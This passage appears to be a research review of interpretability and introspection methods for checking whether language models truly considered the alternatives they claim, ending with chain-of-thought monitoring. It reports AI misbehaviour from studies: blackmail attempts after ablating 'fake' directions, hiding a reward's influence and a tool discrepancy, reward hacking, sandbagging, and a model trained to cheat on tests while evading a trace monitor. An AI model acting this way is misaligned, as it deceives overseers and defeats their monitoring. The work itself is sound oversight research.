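Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, takes much less. It turns the activations at any layer and token into a ranked list of words. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the lens as a way to find information that a model does not output but could if asked.

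Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with the activations *h*ₗ,ₜ at layer *l* and token *t*. They calculate how a tiny change there would affect the final-layer activations *f*ₜ′ at the same token and every later one. They then average the result over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

*J*ₗ = E[∂*f*ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ], for *t*′ ≥ *t*

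To read a particular set of activations, they calculate

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

Here norm, *W* and softmax are the model's final steps for turning activations into token probabilities. Averaging over many prompts identifies the words that the activations would tend to make the model say in general, rather than in one context.

In one example, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens gave "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "spider" for "ant" by exchanging the strengths of the two words' directions in the activations and leaving the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus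 4.5. In a couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version of this ablation cut accuracy almost to zero on the two-step questions, but barely changed it on multiple-choice exams or judgements of whether a text was positive. Accuracy on mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning.

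A model can therefore do a lot without the representations that the lens reads. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in its language. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, if a coding assistant has learned to avoid hash maps on small devices routinely, the lens might not detect the rejection.

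The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so a hash map would probably appear as "hash" and "map", possibly far apart in the list. The researchers are developing versions for longer phrases. Even with a perfect vocabulary, the list wouldn't show how the words relate. If it contained "hash", "list", "memory" and "waste", a reader couldn't tell which option wastes memory, or whether the model has compared them.

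In the experiment most relevant to claims about alternatives, the prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B, said that the last choice had made it happy or sad, and told it to consider repeating or switching. At the end of the prompt, the lens strongly showed only the strategy the model went on to use, although the prompt had named both. Swapping the two strategies' directions reversed the choice. This is good evidence that the lens can detect a decision, but also suggests a rejected option may be hard to detect by the time the model has decided.

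A rejected option seems to appear in the lens's output for a blackmail scenario like the one Macar and colleagues used. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens gave words such as "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as the model considering coercion. They may be right, but anyone who read the emails in the prompt would probably think of blackmail, even if they weren't considering committing it.

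The researchers then removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This tests whether the model had rejected blackmail because the scenario looked staged, not whether it had evaluated blackmail as an option. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises a further problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write that the scenario is fake, and what it writes can affect what it does next.

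Nanda and two colleagues replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, though some effects were weaker. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the addition example to choice blindness in people. They also note that the 25 or so word directions that may be active at once seem to express only a handful of separate ideas. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors suggest that models might use these representations to deliberate about different options and assess them against their goals. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of the experiments above shows a model doing it.

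### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* describes activations in sentences, so it can express relations that a list of words cannot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first, the verbaliser *V*, receives one set of activations *h* and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average error

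‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to better reconstructions. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

If the activations can be reconstructed from a description, the description carries information about them, but some of its sentences may still be false. For example, the two copies might have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

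The descriptions still contained many false claims about the prompt. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser might name a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers could check these claims only because they had the prompt, and they have no such record for checking a claim that the model was weighing two options.

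Researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. On the carrot couplet, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break suggested a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half of the attempts worked, giving lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

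Another of their experiments is more relevant to claims about alternatives. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the descriptions of its activations, it was weighing odd and even answers and had not settled on either.

The verbaliser may have added the apparent weighing of a rejected option. The prompt contains a conflict between the request and the reward, which the verbaliser could easily turn into a story about deliberation. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference to steer the model. Odd answers became more common, and the change was larger than with a random direction. This is decent evidence that the model's representation of the reward affected its choice, but weaker evidence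 that the model compared the two kinds of answer.

In a stronger example of competing alternatives, Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. In the graph, features for both answers influenced the output, though those for 491 did so more strongly, so the rejected answer was part of the computation that produced the choice. Neither method showed the model checking whether 492 might be right.

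The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model reported its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to hide it. Likewise, if a description mentions a hash map only while the assistant is writing its explanation, that is no evidence that the assistant considered one before choosing.

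### Activation oracles and answers given at once

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain, researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know from the text that produced the activations, such as what a hidden system prompt contained. They can check new answers of the same kind against the text too. A tester could ask an oracle whether the coding assistant considered a hash map, but the oracle would have to generalise from facts about text to facts about deliberation, for which there are no known answers to train on. The question also names the option, so the oracle might say yes just because a hash map is an obvious alternative.

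Researchers have tested whether tools like these can reveal reasoning that a model never writes. They gave open models easy competition math problems and required an immediate answer. They then used natural language autoencoders to describe the activations just before the answer, and searched the descriptions for the method and intermediate results.

The descriptions contained hints of reasoning but rarely a coherent argument. In one of the best cases, Gemma 3 27B had to find the slope of a line, and the description included the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. More often, the descriptions mixed plausible steps with irrelevant numbers and methods. Some included several candidate answers, as if the model had narrowed the possibilities and then guessed. They did not explain why the model had preferred one candidate to the others.

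The verbaliser may also have guessed the reasoning from the parts of the problem and answer it could recover. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer replies but also showed signs of guessing.

Gemma corrected a mistake after one description was edited, but this is poor evidence that the description had identified the cause of the mistake. Gemma had to find the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers edited this part to describe the actual problem, Gemma got the answer right. Across 65 problems, however, edits of this kind corrected 11 answers, and edits borrowed from other problems corrected 10, so almost any disturbance might have worked as well.

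### Weakening the rejected option

Most of the interventions above change the option the model chose, an intermediate step, or a reason. To test whether a rejected option mattered, a tester should weaken its representation before the model chooses and see whether the choice or the comparison changes.

For the coding assistant, the tester first needs a direction *v* for "hash map". It could come from the Jacobian lens or from the difference between two edited descriptions. Removing it from the activations *h* gives

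*h*′ = *h* − [(*v* · *h*) / (*v* · *v*)] *v*

The tester makes this change in the layers and at the tokens where the hash map appears, reruns the model many times, and compares the results with those from a random change of the same size.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of unaltered runs end with a sorted list, 20% with a hash map and 10% with a database. If the change only stops the model from choosing a hash map, the other two options should keep their 7-to-1 ratio, so the sorted list would rise to 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%, and the database to 12.5%. If the database rises to 30% instead, the hash map had probably been affecting how the model compared the other two. For example, the model may have chosen the sorted list mainly because it used less memory than a hash map.

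Unchanged proportions would not show that the model ignored the hash map, because it could have scored each option separately. If the hash map was a distant second, removing it may hardly affect the choice even if the model evaluated it carefully. The tester could then look for changes in the written comparison, but hash maps may disappear from the trace just because removing the concept made the word harder to write.

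It may therefore be better to edit what the model represents about the hash map than to remove the hash map. If a description of the activations includes "a hash map would waste memory", the tester can change it to "a hash map would save memory" and steer the model with the difference between the corresponding activations. A shift towards hash maps would suggest that the model's assessment of their memory use affected its choice, which comes much closer to showing evaluation than the presence of the word does. As a control, the tester should make the same edit about a database, since any praise of saving memory might push the model towards more compact designs.

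Unlike the strengthening that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried, weakening cannot give a rejected option an influence it lacked in the original run. But it may miss part of the representation. Nanda expects removals based on the Jacobian lens to take out only a fraction of a concept. If weakening the hash map has no effect, the tester should therefore try the same procedure on the sorted list, which the assistant chose, before interpreting the result. If that doesn't change the assistant's choice either, the procedure is probably too weak to test the hash map.

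## Whether a later explanation draws on the earlier decision

If weakening "hash map" in the activations changes what the coding assistant chooses, the option mattered to the decision. But the assistant's later sentence, "I considered a hash map", could still be a correct guess based on the programmer's message and its own code. To rule this out, a tester has to show either that the report contains correct information about the decision that an outsider could not infer, or that the report changes when the internal record of the decision changes.

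### Privileged access

A model has *privileged access* to a fact about itself if it can report the fact more accurately than an observer with the same evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the observer should have no special knowledge and should use no more computation than the model. Otherwise, a researcher with a good probe could match almost any report. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person then wakes up and reads the thermometer. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it.

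The researchers tested a similar case, in which a model judges its temperature setting from a sentence it has just written. GPT-4.1 and three other models nearly always called the setting high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Models that had not written the sentence were just as accurate, and no model did better than chance.

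The observer should be a different model, or the same model reading the conversation as a quotation in a new prompt. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so a second copy of the coding assistant that continues exactly the same conversation has the same access as the first.

### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of privileged access. The researchers asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter. The models were poor at this until the researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples and compared how well the two models predicted the first one's behaviour on new tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while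 GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. Giving the outside model more examples did not close the gap.

One of their results is relevant to unchosen options. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it is well calibrated, it would predict "a" as its second letter with a probability of 70%. After training, the models' predictions matched the probabilities of their second and third most likely behaviours as well as the first, even though the training examples showed only the most likely one. The models therefore seem to have some information about answers they would usually not give. But these predictions, like a count of reruns, describe what a model might say rather than what it considered in one run.

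The advantage also disappeared in the cases that matter most for explanations. Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for the advantage. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict itself well for the same reason that it would predict a near twin well. They tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in grammar. A model's direct preference between sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ is

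Δ_direct = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

They also asked each model which sentence was better and calculated a second preference, Δ_asked, from the probabilities of its two possible replies. If models have privileged access, model A's Δ_asked should match its own Δ_direct better than model B's, even when A and B are almost the same. The 21 open models included versions that differed only in their random starting weights. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's direct preferences, but a model's replies matched its own direct preferences no better than this trend predicted.

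This result shows that the observer models in Binder and colleagues' study were too different from the models they predicted to settle the question. A model more similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama itself did. The result does not refute the study, because the 21 models were not trained to predict themselves and judging grammar is a different task.

### Reports that an observer can guess from the input

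Some experiments ask models to report facts that researchers have calculated from the models' activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that these facts can often be inferred from the input, so a model may not need to examine its activations to report them correctly.

Singh and colleagues retested a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which Llama models were given sentences labelled according to the models' own activations and had to label new ones. A simple classifier given only the words, before any of the model's layers had processed them, did at least as well as the models. In another version, the labels came from a probe for whether a sentence described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues instead trained the probe on random labels, so that its output no longer matched any obvious meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they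 would have scored by always giving the most common label.

The second retest is more relevant to rejected options. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had measured how strongly a model's activations represented a true answer and a false one that the prompt supported. They also asked the models to predict which of three groups each strength fell into, and the models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that the prompt contained a false claim. It was right 48% to 57% of the time and matched or beat the models in every comparison. The models may still have had some access to the competing answers, but this experiment cannot show that, because simple properties of the names, perhaps how common they are, predict the result at least as well.

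Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold and be right every time without representing anything about its own states. That is a fair point about the word "introspection", but a reliable causal link from the decision to the report would still help in judging a claim about a hash map, even if the model, like that program, represented nothing about its own states.

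### Telling the model it chose something else

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice blindness swaps to test people and models. In the first experiment, 50 online workers compared pairs of AI responses, as people do to produce training data, and chose the better one. On 4 of the 20 trials, Wu used the next page to present the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. The workers missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

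In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen, even though they did not report the swap. In 21%, the reasons matched the swapped response, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. So a person's reasons may draw on the real decision even when the person doesn't notice that the outcome has changed. Language models did most of the classifying of reasons, with manual checks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

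Wu then had 15 models choose between responses and give reasons, and told them in the next turn that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. But the original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, so a model could catch the error just by rereading.

In another version, the first turn contained only a label for the chosen response, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu presents this jump as the general result in the abstract, but only four of the 15 models became significantly worse without their reasons. Six still caught almost every error, and one did better without them.

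Even in these runs, the model could still see the label itself. DeepSeek-R1 therefore accepted a statement that its own previous message contradicted, which looks more like going along with the user than lacking a memory. In a separate condition, the user correctly stated the model's choice but argued for the other response, and the median model gave in to the argument 91.4% of the time. These results are a good reason to avoid leading questions, but they are weak evidence about whether a model can access its earlier decision, because a model can catch the swap just by reading the conversation and may accept it out of politeness.

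The wording around a question can also shift a model's reports about things other than its choices. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task and asked them to rate their strain from 1 to 7. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used a tool that supposedly restored their "equilibrium" but did nothing for the task. A tester who asks "Did you also consider a hash map?" may likewise get an answer that reflects the suggestion.

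### Putting a word in the model's mouth

A better test keeps the text the same and changes only the activations. The text then gives an observer no evidence of the change, so any difference in the report must come from inside the model. Lindsey ran several experiments of this kind using *concept injection*, which steers the model with a direction that represents a known concept.

In one experiment, researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models made no false detections in 100 trials without an injection. The model often noticed the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it was not inferring the injection from its own text.

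Another experiment is more relevant to later explanations, because it asks about something the model has already said:

1. The model reads a sentence and has to name the word that comes to mind.
2. The researcher overrides its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. In the next turn, the researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. It usually replies that it was an accident.
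4. The researcher repeats the conversation but injects "bread" into the activations before the forced word. The model is now more likely to say that it meant it.

Lindsey ran this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Injecting "bread" after the forced word, while the model was reading the question, did not have a similar effect. The changes were largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, where they exceeded any effect of injecting a random concept. The model's judgement about its own reply therefore depended partly on whether its activations before the reply had matched the word.

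This is the best evidence here that a model's later account can draw on an earlier internal state, but such an account can still be partly made up. When the model accepted "bread" as its own, it invented a reason why the word had come to mind, although the real reason was the injection. The model can also answer the question just by checking whether the word fits what it was about to say, without any record of other words it might have said.

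Singh and colleagues challenge the first of these experiments. A model that reports an injected thought may have noticed only that something is odd. To test this, they added trials in which they left the activations alone and made the prompt odd, with text such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, but they also reported injections in many of the trials with the odd prompt. When the researchers added "the input was manipulated" as a possible reply, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection.

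They could not test Lindsey's Claude models and did not repeat the forced-word experiment. General oddness is a weaker explanation for that experiment's result, because a random concept should be about as odd as "bread" but has less effect.

Smaller models may be unable to report even that their computation was altered. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether this had happened. Their reports separated real changes from sham ones with an AUC of 0.5007, which is no better than guessing. Probes on the same activations detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change, so the activations held information that the reports left out. One of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no reply every time, but it was less confident in that reply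 when its activations had been altered (AUC 0.647).

### Tracing a hint from the decision to the explanation

An injected concept is an artificial cause. Eftekharizadeh instead planted a hint that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was wrong, and looked for the hint's influence on the explanation that followed. The table shows how much the hint increased the share of answers that matched it, and how often the explanations named it as a cause.

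| Model | Increase from the hint | Explanations that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

To test whether the explanations used the hint without mentioning it, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed, asked the model why it had chosen that answer, and altered the activations in two main ways.

The first test was to copy activations from the decision into the explanation. This shifted the model's predicted next words by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run with a different hint shifted them by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from elsewhere, whatever hint they carried. On its own, the 0.194 shift would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses the hint.

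The second was to fit a direction that represents which option the hint named, then remove it from the activations at the last token before the answer. The directions fitted well, accounting for 94% to 97% of the differences between hints. Let *p* be the model's probabilities for the first word of its explanation, *p*\* the probabilities after the edit, and *p*′ the probabilities if the prompt really contained a different hint. The effect of the edit is

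Δ = [(*p*\* − *p*) · *u*] / [(*p*′ − *p*) · *u*]

where *u* is the change in log probabilities that the different hint produces. An effect of 1 means that the edit did as much as changing the hint.

For each direction, Eftekharizadeh built two controls. One was a random direction with the typical shape of the model's activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure applied to scrambled labels, so that it carried no information about which option the hint had named. If *θ* is the effect of the real direction and *θ*₀ the effect of a control, then

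*R* = |*θ*₀| / |*θ*|

is the share of the effect that the control reproduces. To pass, the upper end of the 95% interval for *R* had to be below 0.5.

The largest effect was 0.0028, in Llama-3.2-3B, or about 0.3% of the effect of changing the hint. This was clearly larger than the random direction's effect, so a comparison with that direction alone would have looked like a success. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size, so most of it was unrelated to the hint. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% and failed the same test.

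A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed in one respect. Replacing the hint's component with the one for a different hint had an effect of 0.00047, which was larger than both controls in every repetition. However, the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, which could explain the difference. Removing the component had looked promising in earlier data from the same model, with an effect of 0.0018, but the effect on the final test data was −0.0006, indistinguishable from zero.

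Changing the hint also changes whether it agrees with the answer the model is explaining, so even a clear positive result could be due to either change. Eftekharizadeh rightly concludes only that these tests failed to establish a link. The tests would probably have missed many real links, because they edited only one token at one layer. The researcher chose that layer because the hint was easiest to decode there. In two of the models it was layer 2 or 3, and later layers could read the hint from the prompt again.

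Eftekharizadeh's results are compatible with Lindsey's. Lindsey showed that some large models' reports can respond to a strong signal planted before the reply. Eftekharizadeh looked for a naturally occurring signal in much smaller models and found none that survived the controls. It is still unknown whether a large model normally uses information left over from its decision when it explains a choice.

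### Training models to report accurately

If a model contains the information but does not use it in its report, training might teach it to do so. In a simple demonstration from Ferrara's study, a model trained to report this kind of interference correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, in a test using directions it had not seen in training.

In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues tested something closer to explaining a choice. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of fictional people, using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense. The models could then report these weights quite accurately without seeing their own choices, and they became more accurate with practice in reporting.

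In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated this with open models to see when accurate reporting appears. One of their 100 characters was Gregor Samsa, choosing between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. They trained the models only on the choices, then compared three sets of attribute weights: those used to generate the training choices, those inferred from the model's own choices, and those the model reported when asked in a separate conversation.

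| Training step (32-billion-parameter Qwen3) | Choices against training weights | Reports against choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose but did not learn to report how they chose, and two of them gave reports that tended to be the reverse of the truth. A model can therefore make good decisions while explaining them badly, even if it eventually learns to explain them well.

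Atkinson and colleagues think the reports improved because training moved the preferences to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use them. Their explanation is supported by a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

The researchers also propose a way to identify accurate reports without checking their content. They estimated how much each part of the trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. This measure addresses the hardest part of verifying a claim about considered alternatives, which is whether the report comes from the process it describes. But all the accurate models were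 built on the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier one, so the measure may partly reflect how long a model was trained.

All of this concerns stable preferences. As Singh and colleagues point out about the original experiment, a model that reports how much Samsa dislikes noise may be recalling something it learned about Samsa, without monitoring any particular decision. It could report every weight correctly and still be wrong about which washing machine it nearly chose.

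Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, do train on single decisions. They insert a word into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone finishing a colleague's report might change the apparent motive from kindness to taking credit. The model then explains its answer and earns a reward of

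*r* = 1 if (it mentions the word) = (the word changed the answer), and 0 otherwise.

The researchers balanced the two kinds of case, so always mentioning the word would earn the reward only half the time. Before training, whether a model mentioned a word was almost uncorrelated with whether the word had influenced it. After training, the correlation on new questions with inserted words was 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

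Models given ordinary training on correct yes-or-no labels learned to predict whether a word had changed their answer, but they still tended not to mention the word when they had to explain that answer. A model can evidently have usable information about a decision and leave it out of an explanation because it has not been taught to include it.

Cheah and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their rewards. They determined which words mattered from the original model's answers and did not update these labels as training changed the model, so some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old labels. They also do not compare the trained model with another model trained on the same labels, so they cannot rule out that it learned which words tend to matter to models in general. Training on inserted words transferred only weakly to hints about what a user believes,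 with a correlation of 0.18 for Llama and no such effect for Qwen.

### Testing a report about a rejected option

The researchers in these experiments never ask a model which option it rejected in a particular decision. The forced-word test concerns a single reply, but the question is about the word the model produced. Cheah and colleagues reward a model for naming an influence that researchers can verify by removing it. Researchers have no such check for options a model considered silently, so it is harder to train a model to report them.

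A tester with access to the coding assistant's weights could adapt the forced-word test. In the conversation, the assistant would choose a sorted list without naming any alternative. The tester would inject the "hash map" direction just before the choice, leave the text unchanged, and then ask an open question, such as "Which other option came closest?" As controls, the tester would repeat this with a "database" direction, with a hash map direction fitted to scrambled labels, and with the real hash map direction injected after the choice, keeping all edits the same size.

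Suppose the assistant names a hash map in 30% of runs without an injection and 70% with one. If the scrambled direction raises the figure to 58%, it reproduces 28 of the 40 points, so *R* is 0.7 and most of the effect is not specific to hash maps. If the scrambled direction raises it only to 34%, *R* is 0.1, and the assistant's report probably draws on what the activations contained before the choice.

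That would show that the assistant can report a strong, planted signal, but ordinary consideration may leave a much weaker one. The tester should therefore also take runs in which the assistant answered "hash map" when forced to answer halfway through the trace. For each run, the tester should remove the trace from the text and ask for the explanation twice, once with the original activations for the final answer and once with those activations recomputed from the shortened text. If the assistant names the hash map more often with the original activations, and weakening "hash map" in them removes the difference, then its report depends on information left over from the decision.

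## How much weight oversight can give such claims

How much weight a model's claim about the alternatives it considered deserves depends on what the person relying on it can check and on what happens if the claim is false.

### Who relies on these claims

Developers have the most access because they hold the weights, the activations and the raw traces. They use automated monitors, usually other language models, to read traces in bulk. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such monitors to look for misbehaviour in its newest models and in agents working inside the company. One target is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. A monitor may have to assess whether a line such as "I considered fixing the bug, but the test itself looks wrong" is credible.

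Outside auditors see what a developer agrees to show them. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR transcripts covering a longer period than the incidents did and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

Users often have to decide whether to let an agent act. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, covers set-ups in which someone approves steps as the agent works. With a commercial model, that person typically sees the proposed step, the agent's explanation and at most a summary of the trace. If the agent writes "I considered archiving these files, but it's safe to delete them", the user can't check whether it considered archiving. They can open the files to check whether deleting them is safe, which matters more.

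People affected by a decision have the least access to the model's reasoning. When an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles that person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention reasoning traces or rejected options. A bank that uses another company's model may see only a summary of the model's reasoning. In that case, if the bank writes "the system also considered a smaller loan", neither the bank nor the customer can check this. The bank can say much more reliably what information it gave the model, what the model recommended and what its staff did next.

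### The case for monitoring reasoning traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect traces to be useful. The first, necessity, is that information in a transformer moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second, propensity, is that models often write down reasoning they could have done silently. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their traces.

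METR's experiments with hard clues support the argument from necessity, which holds that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. But comparing two familiar data structures rarely takes a long series of steps, so most claims about considered alternatives depend on a model's propensity to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues consider propensity less robust than necessity.

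Oversight can also give more weight to an incriminating statement than to a reassuring one. A model that is behaving well would seldom write "Let's hack", so the phrase is strong evidence of a problem. But a careful model and a careless one might both write "I considered a safer option". Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that a whole trace can reveal misbehaviour but is only weak evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write its reasoning down.

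Developers now measure how useful traces are. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score traces for *legibility* (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and *coverage* (whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on difficult questions. Guan and colleagues instead measure *monitorability* (whether a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour). They consider complete faithfulness too strict a standard. A model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation.

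Checking whether a trace contains everything needed to explain and predict a model's choice is a sensible way to catch misbehaviour, but a high score is little evidence about which alternatives the model considered. A trace could pass this check for the choice of a sorted list even if it omitted a hash map the model had rejected, or included a comparison with one that the model never made.

The scores can also mislead for statistical reasons. In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers run each problem 30 times with an intervention, such as a hint, and 30 times without it, and estimate the effect from the difference, much as Bürger and colleagues did. OpenAI originally kept every problem with a positive estimate, including many where the effect was just noise. During one training run, the model mostly stopped *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, so the monitor had little to find and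 monitorability seemed to fall. Guan and colleagues now select problems using 60% of the samples and calculate the score from the rest. The same precaution would also help anyone who searches many runs for signs of a rejected option.

### How training can make traces less informative

Korbak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues as evidence that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read traces as well as actions. They also cite it in support of the warning that training a model's reasoning directly may make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model decides.

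Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show this kind of damage in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. When they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, the traces' average score for coverage and legibility on difficult science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480, on a scale from 0 to 4. The loss was much greater when they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pass programming tests while evading a monitor that read its traces. That model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating.

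They then tried to repair the traces. For a prompt *x*, they sampled *n* traces, each with its own output. A trace *z* with output *o* earned a reward of

*r* = (1/|*o*|) [log *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ *p*(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ))]

where |*o*| is the length of the output and *z*ₖ runs over all the sampled traces. The reward is high when a trace makes its own output much more likely than the other traces do. The researchers also penalised changes in which outputs followed from a given trace, so that the model could not easily develop a private code. After this training the model cheated on 26.6% of problems, and the monitor caught 37.4% of that cheating, with few false alarms.

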